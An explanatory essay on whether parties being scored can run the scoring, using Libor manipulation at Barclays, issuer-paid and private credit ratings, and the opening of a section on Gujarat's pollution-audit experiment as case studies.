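# Can an entity that is being scored also run the scoring system?

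## The parts of a scoring system and how an interested operator can bend them

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or Libor, was a set of daily interest rates that represented what large banks paid to borrow from one another. From the 1980s until 2023, lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages and business loans, and traders used it to settle derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on some other figure. The discussion paper of HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), an inquiry led by the British regulator Martin Wheatley, estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to Libor by 2012. Libor was also a scoring system. Each bank reported its own borrowing cost, market participants treated that number as a grade of the bank's health, and the banks' own trade association, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), ran the system. Many other ratings,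 reviews and leaderboards are also run partly by the parties they score. Libor is unusually well documented because regulators later obtained the banks' emails.

At 11 each morning, London time, every bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow if it asked other banks for offers and accepted them. The bank did not need to have borrowed anything that day. Its "submitters", who worked on the desk that managed its cash, made the estimate. The data company Thomson Reuters then discarded the highest and lowest answers, averaged the rest and published the result, along with each bank's individual answer. The dollar panel had 16 banks until February 2011, and the calculation left out the top four and bottom four answers, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) in which the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, fined Barclays.

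A bank could want to submit a low figure because it made the bank look healthy. During the financial crisis, a bank that admitted to paying more than its rivals to borrow invited rumours. In September 2007, Bloomberg asked in an article what was wrong at Barclays after the bank's submissions in three currencies were the highest. A bank could also want a high figure one day and a low one the next, because its traders held derivatives whose payouts depended on Libor.

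Both motives were present at Barclays, which settled with British and American authorities on 27 June 2012. The FSA counted at least 173 requests from derivatives traders to the bank's dollar submitters between January 2005 and May 2009. It compared 111 of them with what Barclays then submitted and found that about 70% of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14% were not, and the rest were unclear. On a day in March 2006 when the traders had a very large position settling, a submitter told one of them, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% where 4.91% was right. The reputational cases involved bigger gaps. On 29 November 2007 a submitter planned to report 5.50% for one-month dollars, when the offer Barclays saw in the market was 5.60%. Colleagues on a conference call overruled him for fear of bad press, and the bank reported 5.30%.

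Barclays paid £59.5 million in Britain, $200 million to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, and $160 million under an agreement with the US Justice Department (CFTC, 2012). The CFTC charged Barclays with attempted manipulation and false reporting, and the FSA wrote of a risk that the published rates would be manipulated. The settlement therefore established what Barclays did to its own submissions. How far Libor itself moved is a separate question that depends on how the submissions were averaged.

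### One false figure among eight

Discarding the extremes is only a partial defence against a single liar. Suppose eight banks on a panel honestly report 3.00, 3.02, 3.04 and so on up to 3.14, and the rule is to drop the two highest and two lowest answers and average the other four.

| Reports | Figures left after the trim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All eight honest | 3.04, 3.06, 3.08, 3.10 | 3.07 |
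| The bank at 3.10 reports 2.90 | 3.02, 3.04, 3.06, 3.08 | 3.05 |
| The banks at 3.08 and 3.10 both report 2.90 | 3.00, 3.02, 3.04, 3.06 | 3.03 |
| The banks at 3.06, 3.08 and 3.10 all report 2.90 | 2.90, 3.00, 3.02, 3.04 | 2.99 |

When only one bank lies, its false 2.90 is discarded but still lowers the average. It takes one of the two discarded places at the bottom, so 3.02, which would otherwise have been discarded, is counted in place of the bank's true figure of 3.10. Barclays' traders understood this. In two emails from early 2006 that the FSA quotes, traders asked for submissions so extreme that Barclays would get "kicked out" of the average.

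The trim does limit the damage one or two banks can do. A bank acting alone can lower the result to 3.05 but no further, whether it reports 2.00 or zero. With three banks that limit disappears, because the trim discards only the two lowest answers and the third false figure counts. If the three banks in the last row reported 1.00 instead of 2.90, the result would fall to about 2.5.

Even small changes in the rate could be worth a lot of money. One Barclays trader wrote in March 2006 that about 80 billion was due to have its rate set on a single Monday. On $80 billion over three months, a hundredth of a percentage point comes to $2 million. The real dollar rate was an average over eight banks, so a submitter who lowered one answer by a hundredth of a percentage point could move the result by at most an eighth of that, worth up to $250,000 on that position.

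On a website where anyone can open an account, one person can supply the second and third false answers alone. Computer scientists call these accounts Sybil identities: many accounts that look independent but have one controller. Libor was at little risk from them, because a committee admitted banks to the panels by size, reputation and expertise, and setting up several international banks to shift an average would be impractical. But traders at different banks could still collude. Barclays' traders made at least 63 requests to traders at other firms for help with submissions, 56 of them about Euribor, Libor's euro counterpart, which had a panel of at least 40 banks.

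### Transactions in place of opinions

The final report of HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) recommended reforming Libor rather than replacing it, because too many contracts depended on the rate. It proposed taking Libor away from the BBA, regulating both submission and administration, and requiring banks to support their submissions with data on actual transactions. But banks had largely stopped making each other unsecured loans lasting months, and many of the 150 rates published each day had hardly any transactions to check against.

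Regulators eventually wound Libor down, and the last dollar rates from the bank panel appeared on 30 June 2023. Its main successor for dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans against US government bonds. Manipulating a rate of this kind is more expensive than giving a false opinion, which costs nothing, because the manipulator has to trade at a bad price. It is still possible, however. In early 2007 a Barclays trader was already planning with outsiders to "push the cash downwards" on a settlement day, hoping that real money-market trades would influence other banks' Euribor answers.

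The old rates were based on opinion, which was central to the criminal cases. Tom Hayes, formerly of UBS and Citigroup, and Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, went to prison for conspiracy to defraud. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that a submission that took trading advantage into account could not, as a matter of law, be honest. The Supreme Court held that this was wrong because a bank's borrowing cost was a matter of judgement, usually within a range, and whether a number was the submitter's genuine opinion was a question of fact for the jury. Hayes admitted pushing for helpful numbers inside the range but denied asking for any outside it, and his jury did not get to consider that defence.

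The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and it did not find that the traders had behaved honestly. Still, the Court of Appeal quashed five more convictions on 7 October 2026, according to the CCRC (2026), the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports that prosecutors did not oppose those appeals and sought no retrial of Hayes or Palombo. *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that two days later the same court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty, and would give its reasons later. One of the nine British convictions still stands.

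None of this undoes the Barclays settlement, which the bank reached with two regulators and the criminal fraud section of the US Justice Department, without a jury trial. But the 2025 ruling means that when a scoring rule takes an opinion as its input and honest opinions cover a range, a supplier can pick whichever end suits it, and the number alone will never prove that it broke the rule.

### Who does what, and who gains

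Splitting a scoring system into separate jobs is useful because an interested party may do little harm in one and a great deal in another. The Libor column below is based on HM Treasury's account of the rate's governance.

| Role | Job | Who did it for Libor |
|---|---|---|
| Rated party | Receives the score | Each panel bank, since the market read its answer as a sign of its health |
| Supplier of inputs | Provides the facts or opinions behind the score | The same bank's submitters |
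| Scorer | Turns inputs into a score | Thomson Reuters |
| Record keeper | Collects and holds the inputs and past scores | Thomson Reuters, for the BBA |
| Publisher | Releases the score | Thomson Reuters, for the BBA |
| Judge of appeals | Settles complaints and disciplines suppliers | A BBA committee with a chair and two deputies from panel banks |
| Payer | Bears the cost | Customers of licensed data services, and the banks that prepared submissions |
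| Reader | Relies on the score | Borrowers, lenders, traders, regulators |

An operator is anyone who collects inputs, computes scores, or keeps or publishes the record. One organisation may do all of this, or several may share the work, as with Libor. Banks supplied Libor's inputs and also heard the complaints, while an outside company did the arithmetic. The problems in the Barclays case came from the banks' two roles, not from faulty averaging.

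By spring 2008 the press was openly doubting Libor, and the BBA consulted its members about the accuracy of their submissions. Barclays' reply came from a manager who had been telling submitters to lower their figures, and the reply did not mention this. In August the BBA announced that all the contributing banks were confident in their submissions, and it kept the existing process. Barclays resumed lowering its figures in September, when the markets seized up again.

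A stake is anything the operator gains or loses when a particular score goes up or down. The operator's most direct stake is in its own score. It may also own the thing that receives the score, or own something whose value follows the score, as Barclays' derivatives desk did. It may be paid by the rated parties, as trade associations ordinarily are. Or it may compete with them, as the bankers on the BBA committee did, and be tempted to mark them down. English law has an old maxim that no one may be judge in their own cause. Chief Justice Edward Coke relied on it in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610) against the London College of Physicians, which tried doctors for practising without its licence and kept half of the fines.

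A reader can know that an operator has a stake in a score and still not know which way to correct it. In September 2007, Barclays' traders wanted a high three-month dollar rate, which one submitter said was worth "a couple of million dollars a basis point" (a hundredth of a percentage point). That same month, senior managers worried that the bank's submissions already looked too high.

### What an operator can change

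Suppose now that all eight banks in the example answer honestly, but the operator wants a result lower than 3.07. It can lower the result in several ways.

- It can choose the inputs. Replacing the bank at 3.14 with one at 2.98 gives 3.05, the same result as the lie did.
- It can set the weights. Dropping three answers from the top and one from the bottom also gives 3.05.
- It can omit something. If the 3.14 submission goes missing and the usual trim applies to the other seven, the answer is 3.06.
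- It can delay, and trade on the figure before anyone else has it, or hold it back until a contract has settled on the previous day's rate.
- It can retract a published 3.07 as an error and issue something else.
- It can backdate, by adding an answer after seeing all the others and giving it a morning timestamp.
- It can show a split view, meaning different versions of the same record to different readers. A borrower sees 3.05, a lender sees 3.07, and each version looks complete.

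Every scoring system needs inputs and weights, and an operator can find a respectable reason for almost any choice of them, so it is hard to object to the choosing in itself. The timing of the choice matters a good deal, because a rule announced before the inputs arrive is much harder to fit to a desired answer than one chosen afterwards.

Delaying publication also has mixed effects. Wheatley's final report recommended withholding each bank's individual answer for three months, because daily publication made banks worry about looking weak and showed would-be manipulators what everyone else was submitting. Both gave banks a reason to submit false answers. But with the delay, readers can no longer recalculate the average on the same day.

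### An intact record and a sound judgment

Retraction, backdating and split views are all attacks on the record, and cryptography is good at exposing them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly construct other data to match it. A digital signature is a code that shows which holder of a secret key approved a piece of data, and that the data have not changed since. If an operator publishes a hash of all eight answers at 11:10 and adds a ninth at 11:30, anyone who recomputes the hash from the new record will find that it doesn't match. Readers who were shown different records can discover this only if they compare hashes. A hash also can't reveal an answer that the operator left out before computing it.

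If these tools had been used in March 2006, Barclays would have signed its Libor submission of 4.90, the operator would have published the hash, and anyone could have proved afterwards that Barclays submitted 4.90 that morning. But the submitter thought the right figure was 4.91, and signing would not have corrected the submission. Libor's record was in fairly good order even without cryptography, since every submission was published daily and the formula was public. A Barclays manager told the FSA in March 2008 that "the methodology works but if the inputs are lacking" there would be a problem whatever the method.

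A score is verifiable if a reader who does not trust the operator can detect departures from the stated rule with the resources they have. Libor was only partly verifiable. Anyone with a pocket calculator could check the average, but outsiders could not verify the rates at which each bank said it could borrow. Thomson Reuters screened these submissions mainly for mistakes and sudden jumps because, as HM Treasury explains, it is difficult to specify in advance what a manipulative change looks like. Some outsiders were suspicious, but the proof was in the banks' internal messages and phone recordings.

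Even a regulator with access to the bank could miss submissions that were too low. In April 2008 a Barclays manager told the FSA by phone that the bank, which had kept its submissions down as other banks had, was "not clean clean, but clean in principle". Barclays was fined four years later. The FSA later reviewed its own conduct and concluded that, on the information it held, it should have considered the likelihood that banks were submitting rates that were too low.

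## Credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of them. S&P's scale runs from AAA, for an extremely strong capacity to pay, through AA, A, BBB and BB down to D, for a borrower that has missed payments. Pluses and minuses split most of the grades into smaller steps called notches. A bond at BBB− or better is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or junk. The rating affects the interest a borrower pays and which institutions may buy its bonds.

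Unlike the banks that supplied Libor, which reported on themselves, a rating agency reports on somebody else, but the company that wants the rating usually chooses the agency and pays it. This arrangement, which economists call issuer-pays, has been the industry's normal business model since the 1970s.

### Why the agencies stopped charging investors

In 1909 John Moody published a manual grading American railroad bonds and sold it to investors. Fitch and the two firms that later merged to form S&P copied the idea, and for about sixty years investors paid for the ratings.

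*An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) gives two likely reasons why rating agencies began charging the companies they rate instead of investors, though it notes that nobody has thoroughly explored the question. High-speed photocopiers came into wide use in the late 1960s, so investors could copy a rating manual instead of buying one. Borrowers had also come to need ratings. Since 1936, federal regulators had allowed banks to buy only bonds that the manuals rated as investment grade, and state insurance regulators later put ratings into their own rules. A company without a good rating lost some of its largest potential lenders, so it had a reason to pay for one.

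S&P began charging municipal borrowers for ratings in 1968. When a reporter asked whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, an S&P vice president said they would not. Moody's started charging companies in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, created an official category of agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. It admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch at once, but only four other firms over the next 25 years, all of which disappeared through mergers.

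The issuer-pays model let readers see every published rating for free. It also let issuers threaten, for the first time, to take their business to another agency.

### Shading and shopping

An agency can rate a bond too highly in order to win business. Suppose a bank is arranging a bond that an agency's analysts think deserves an A, and the bank mentions that a competitor seems likely to give it AA. The agency can insist on A and risk losing the fee, or it can revisit an assumption, such as how fast the borrower's sales will grow, and pick a value that produces AA. If it picks that value, it keeps the client and the bond sells at a lower interest rate. As with a Libor submission, an outsider is unlikely to be able to prove that the agency chose the figure to win the business.

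Ratings shopping produces the same result without misconduct by any agency. The issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and publishes only the most favourable one. This was easy in the market for securities backed by pools of loans, where an agency traditionally earned its full fee only if the issuer used its rating.

To calculate the bias from shopping, suppose three honest raters judge the same bond with errors *a*, *b* and *c*. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. A positive error means the rating is too favourable.

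- The distance from the lowest to the highest of three numbers is half the sum of the gaps |*a* − *b*|, |*b* − *c*| and |*a* − *c*|, because the widest gap equals the other two added together.
- The difference between two of these errors is normal with a variance of 2, so the average size of each gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 notches.
- The average distance from lowest to highest is therefore 3 × 1.13 ÷ 2, or about 1.69 notches.
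- The errors are symmetric around zero, so the highest is on average half that distance above zero. That is 3/(2√π), or about 0.85 notches.

The published rating is thus 0.85 standard deviations too favourable on average, even though no rater deliberately inflated its rating. It is too high seven times out of eight, because it is too low only when all three raters are too low. The bias grows as more raters are asked.

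| Honest raters consulted | Average error of the most favourable, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Real agencies use similar data and methods, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.75, the bias for three raters falls by half, to 0.42.

A reader who sees all the ratings can avoid the problem by taking the middle one, which has an average error of zero. Lehman Brothers' bond index began doing this in July 2005 (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Before then, it used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings to decide whether a bond was investment grade. That rule is too harsh on average, by 0.56 standard deviations if the two raters are honest and independent. Companies also have little room to shop for ratings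 on American corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every bond that Fitch rates.

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) models this selection effect in the ratings market. Honest raters nearly agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little by asking several of them. They disagree more about a complicated bond, so the standard deviation of their ratings is larger and the published rating is more biased. The model depends on investors taking the published rating at face value. An investor who knew that three independent agencies had looked at the bond could subtract 0.85 standard deviations and be right on average, but issuers had no general duty to reveal how many agencies they had asked.

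### When a good name is worth more than a fee

The agencies' standard answer to concerns about this conflict of interest is that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them. Becker and Milbourn quote Raymond McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, as saying that "reputational capital is more important" in his business. The agencies' argument may well hold for some ratings and not others, and the economic research is mostly about which ones.

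Suppose an agency expects its reputation to earn it $200 million in future profit, and inflating one rating adds one percentage point to the chance of losing that profit. The expected cost is $2 million, so a $1 million fee is not worth the risk. In a boom, when few borrowers default, the added risk of exposure might fall to 0.2 percentage points. The expected cost is then $400,000, and the same $1 million fee makes inflating the rating profitable. Concern for its reputation deters the agency only while the fee is smaller than the added chance of exposure multiplied by the future profit at stake.

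Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet modelled this trade-off over time in *Rating the raters* (2009). In their model, investors cannot tell whether an agency is committed to the truth or honest only when that is profitable, and they revise their opinion as bonds succeed or fail. Reputation keeps the opportunistic agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Otherwise, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings. Investors are therefore most at risk when they trust the agency most. Moody's earned more than 40% of its 2006 revenue from rating securitised debt.

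*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, adds competition and a mixture of trusting and sceptical investors. Inflated ratings become more likely in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are rarer. A second agency can make matters worse, because the issuer can then shop for the better rating. The paper proposes that issuers pay before they see the rating, which weakens the agency's motive to inflate it, and that agencies disclose every rating they produce, which removes the selection effect in the table above.

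The law professor Frank Partnoy disputed the idea that reputation explains why issuers pay. He argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that regulation let agencies also sell access to investors who by law needed a rating. An agency could then lose much of its credibility and still keep its customers.

McDaniel was less confident in private. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes him telling Moody's board in October 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends". He explained that issuers wanted high ratings and investors did not want downgrades of the bonds they already held.

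### Evidence from corporate bonds

Moody's charged companies from 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974, which created a natural experiment because both agencies rated many of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging companies too. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. A rise of that size was worth about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. A general improvement in companies' safety can't explain the rise, because the study used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark.

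S&P's ratings rose only where the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the fees caused the increase. The higher ratings were not necessarily worse, since *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after they adopted issuer-pays. Companies may have told more to an agency they had hired, and S&P's earlier ratings may have been too low. The 1974 evidence therefore shows that the payer affected the score, but not whether readers were worse off.

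Becker and Milbourn tested accuracy more directly, using Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but the growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. Where Fitch gained more, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, became less closely related to bond yields, and predicted default less well. Companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

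Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were already hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn tested for this and found that ordinary accounting ratios predicted default no less well in those industries. Their result for rating levels is fragile, however, because the relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings disappears with different controls for unobserved differences between industries. *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards* found that standards for investment-grade companies tightened by 1.3 notches between 2002 and 2007, when issuer-pays was nearly universal, so issuer-pays does not push corporate ratings steadily upwards.

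An agency can have a stake in a rating through its owners as well as its fees. Moody's became an independent listed company in 2000, and its two large, stable shareholders over the next decade were Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors. *Large Shareholders and Credit Ratings* (2017), by Simi Kedia, Shivaram Rajgopal and Xing Zhou, found that Moody's rated bonds from companies in which those two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did, relative to how the agencies rated other companies. S&P also charged issuers, so the fee alone does not explain the difference, and banning issuers from paying for ratings would not have removed this conflict.

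### The mortgage securities of 2004 to 2007

The largest failure came from a product that was complicated, lucrative and new, which was the theorists' worst case. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the payments in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbed the first losses, and the top one lost money only after those beneath it were wiped out. Banks then pooled tranches from many such deals and divided the pool again to create collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The arranging bank could redesign the layers until an agency's model gave an AAA rating to as much of the deal as possible.

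*The Credit Rating Crisis* counted more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone, and 500 of those securities fell by more than ten notches. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had been rated AAA.

Researchers could detect shading by comparing the agencies' final ratings with the output of their formal models. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), did this for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They found that the AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the agency's own model implied. Such an adjustment can be legitimate, since analysts may know something the model omits, but the plausible reasons the researchers tested explained little of it. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

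The evidence for shopping is more mixed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by just one. It also found that an agency raised its rating above its model's result when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. For CDOs, raising ratings to match a rival therefore looks at least as important as shopping.

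The agencies said in their defence that they had made an honest mistake, as had nearly everyone else. House prices had risen by about 125% between 1997 and 2006, and White describes a widespread belief that they could only go up. Tranches make this kind of mistake very expensive. Suppose there are 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of failing completely, and a top tranche that loses money only if more than 15 fail. If the loans fail independently, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a national housing slump, and each loan has a 23% chance of failing in a slump and a 3% chance otherwise. Each loan's overall chance of failing is still 5%, but the top tranche now loses money nearly one time in ten.

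*When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) examines whether structured securities could have met the AAA standard even if the agencies had faced no conflict of interest. According to the paper, an AAA company bond is meant to have about a 99.9% chance of surviving five years. On the numbers above, the tranche easily meets that standard under one assumption and misses it by a factor of almost a hundred under the other. Past data from a period without a national slump would not have shown which assumption was right.

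Model error surely explains a good part of the collapse, but not why the AAA tranches were bigger than the faulty models allowed, or why agencies moved towards their more lenient competitors. Model error and the conflict of interest also reinforce each other, because an agency that earns money from an optimistic assumption has little reason to look for the flaw in it. The Progressive Policy Institute, in a defence of issuer-pays, points out that even in these markets lower ratings went with higher default rates over ten years. This supports the order of the ratings, but investors and regulators also relied on AAA to mean a particular level of safety, and the ratings failed to provide that.

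The US government sued S&P for fraud in 2013. S&P settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled for about $864 million in 2017. Because both companies settled, no jury decided how much of the failure was bias rather than error.

### The board that Congress nearly created

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have ended the issuer's choice of agency for structured securities. A board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to produce each security's first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and it could have bought further ratings if it wanted them. An agency would have had no reason to please a client that could not hire or dismiss it. Shopping would not have affected the assigned rating either, because one honest rater picked at random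 has an average error of zero. (An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which comes next, tested a similar change.)

Congress dropped the amendment during negotiations between the House and Senate. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required the SEC to study the idea and to adopt it or something better if the study supported doing so. In a December 2012 report, SEC staff recommended a public discussion. The agency held one in May 2013 but never created the board.

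Opponents argued that an agency with a guaranteed supply of work might stop trying to be good at it, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as one the government endorsed. They also argued that the board would need to measure accuracy to reward it with more assignments, which would be difficult because defaults on safe bonds are rare and take years to arrive. An agency that wanted more assignments might also copy the others. These are serious difficulties, but most concern how well an assigned agency would work. Random assignment would have removed the motive to flatter a client even if the agencies were no better at their jobs. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping inflates ratings but argues that ending it would still not make them accurate.

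Dodd-Frank instead increased supervision and disclosure, made the agencies easier to sue, and ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. The liability provision exposed agencies to claims over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale, so the agencies refused permission to quote them. SEC rules required the documents for publicly sold asset-backed securities to include ratings, so new sales stalled. Within days the SEC's staff announced that it would not enforce the requirement. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), Partnoy argues that the reforms failed largely because regulators did not carry them out.

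White preferred removing ratings from regulation to supervising the agencies more closely, because investors could then ignore a bad agency. This would also deal with Partnoy's older complaint that the agencies had guaranteed customers, but regulators would need another measure of risk. The conflict of interest extends to any scheme in which the supervised party picks its supervisor. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes private AI regulators and gives the rating agencies as one of its cautionary examples.

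### Private ratings for insurance companies

The order to remove ratings applied to federal regulators, but states regulate insurance in the United States. Their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still uses ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against each bond. An insurer must hold about $1.5 million against a $100 million bond rated BBB, less than half of what it would need if the bond were rated BB+, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

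Since the end of 2021, these charges have followed ratings much more closely. The NAIC used to sort bonds into six classes, with the same charge for AAA as for A−. It now uses 20 classes. The change was meant to match capital to risk, but it also made a rating one notch higher more valuable.

Over the same years, insurers bought far more private credit, meaning loans and bonds that investment firms arrange outside the public markets. Many of these carry private letter ratings, which the agency discloses only to whoever paid for them and a limited group of investors. US life insurers' holdings with such ratings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of their bond portfolios. Specialised agencies rated about 2,000 private securities in 2019 and 7,000 in 2023, while the big three rated roughly 1,000 in each of those years, according to International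 Monetary Fund figures in Institutional Investor.

Those growth figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a working paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. It uses insurers' annual filings to compare privately and publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Insurers later recorded a credit loss on the privately rated bonds about twice as often, although agencies downgraded them less often. The loss rates were below 1% in both groups. The paper estimates that a private rating was two to three notches higher than a public rating with the same risk of loss. When a bond moved from the NAIC's analysts to a private rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell. Correcting the ratings would require life insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital.

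KBRA, one of the three agencies that issue most of these ratings, published a reply by Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026). They object that an accounting loss is not a default, and that the study counts a one-dollar loss the same as a loss of millions. They also note that the data do not identify the agency behind each rating. The study's strongest results come from speculative bonds, which make up about a tenth of the private ratings, yet the capital estimate lowers every private rating by two notches. They add that even if the estimate is right, it amounts to about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

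KBRA has a stake in the answer, but most of these objections are reasonable. The last one is weaker than it sounds because private ratings are spread unevenly and can exceed 20% of the rated portfolio at insurers affiliated with investment firms such as Apollo, Blackstone and KKR.

Two other studies avoid some of the objections. Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026) compared bonds from the same issuer and still found inflation in the privately rated ones, so the result is not merely due to riskier companies using private ratings. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, looked at severe distress and default instead of accounting losses. Among investment-grade bonds bought between 2020 and 2024, 0.43% of the privately rated ones defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of the publicly rated ones. There was almost no difference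 among speculative bonds. This is the opposite of the pattern KBRA drew from the Columbia paper, though the Chicago study contains only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. There is therefore good evidence that private ratings are too high on average, but much less agreement about which ones are too high.

Looking at defaults alone, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private ratings are inflated by about one notch overall and three for investment-grade bonds. Judging by interest rates can overstate the problem. Insurers earned an extra 1.26 percentage points of interest on privately rated bonds, about what three notches of additional risk would pay, but part of that compensates them for holding bonds that are hard to sell, which ratings are not meant to measure.

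The extra interest also means that the buyers were not fooled. An insurer can collect interest that reflects a bond's actual risk while holding only the capital that its rating requires. If enough of the bonds fail, policyholders suffer, though they never saw the rating. The insurer may well be paying for the rating, too. An investor whose capital requirement depends on a rating wants it to be high. Critics of issuer-pays had long assumed that investors who pay for ratings want them to be accurate, and S&P's harsher ratings before 1974 seemed to confirm this. But *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) had already reported preliminary evidence that the paying client's position could bias a rating, and that a more sophisticated group of investors in the rated company reduced the bias.

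Secrecy makes such scrutiny difficult. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows in a model that trading in a borrower's credit risk restrains agencies, because prices soon expose a mistaken rating. Private ratings face little of that pressure, since few people can see them and the bonds rarely trade. The NAIC does receive the ratings and, since 2022, the agencies' written reasons for them. An earlier NAIC review of 109 securities found that private ratings averaged three notches higher than its staff's, but the NAIC withdrew the review after the industry objected. It planned to let regulators challenge individual ratings from January 2026. Drexler and Polacek describe that power as in force, but KBRA reported in June that the NAIC had delayed it.

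### Egan-Jones and its 25 analysts

Egan-Jones, an American agency, is one of the largest suppliers of private ratings. White noted that in 2013 it was the only officially recognised agency that charged investors alone. In 2025 it issued more than 3,200 private ratings with about 25 analysts, according to *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026), an article in the Swedish business paper Realtid that draws on the Financial Times.

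That comes to 128 ratings per analyst, or roughly one every two working days. The figure is grounds for suspicion, but it is hard to interpret on its own. Moody's had about 1,250 analysts and supervisors for almost a million rated bonds in 2011, or about 800 each, because a single judgement about a government or company can cover many bonds. Private deals usually have their own terms, so one judgement is less likely to cover many of them. Sean Egan, the founder, attributes the pace to technology, including AI, and compares his firm to Tesla. He dismisses his critics as hostile to technology and argues that Egan-Jones brings competition to a market that three firms dominate. He also points out that competitors gave investment-grade ratings to Tricolor, a lender that later went bankrupt.

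The number of ratings per analyst doesn't show whether the ratings are good. Data on defaults by agency would be much better evidence, but the Columbia researchers' data do not identify the agencies. Some large investment firms, Apollo, Blue Owl and Carlyle, have already stated in fund documents that they do not accept Egan-Jones's ratings.

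## The Gujarat experiment that took the choice of auditor away from the audited

Factory pollution is easier to check than a credit rating because a second technician can measure the same chimney a few days later. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists used repeat measurements to test what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

Gujarat has required outside pollution audits since 1996. The High Court ordered them after farmers sued the state over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured what came out of its boiler chimney and waste pipe, and reported to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

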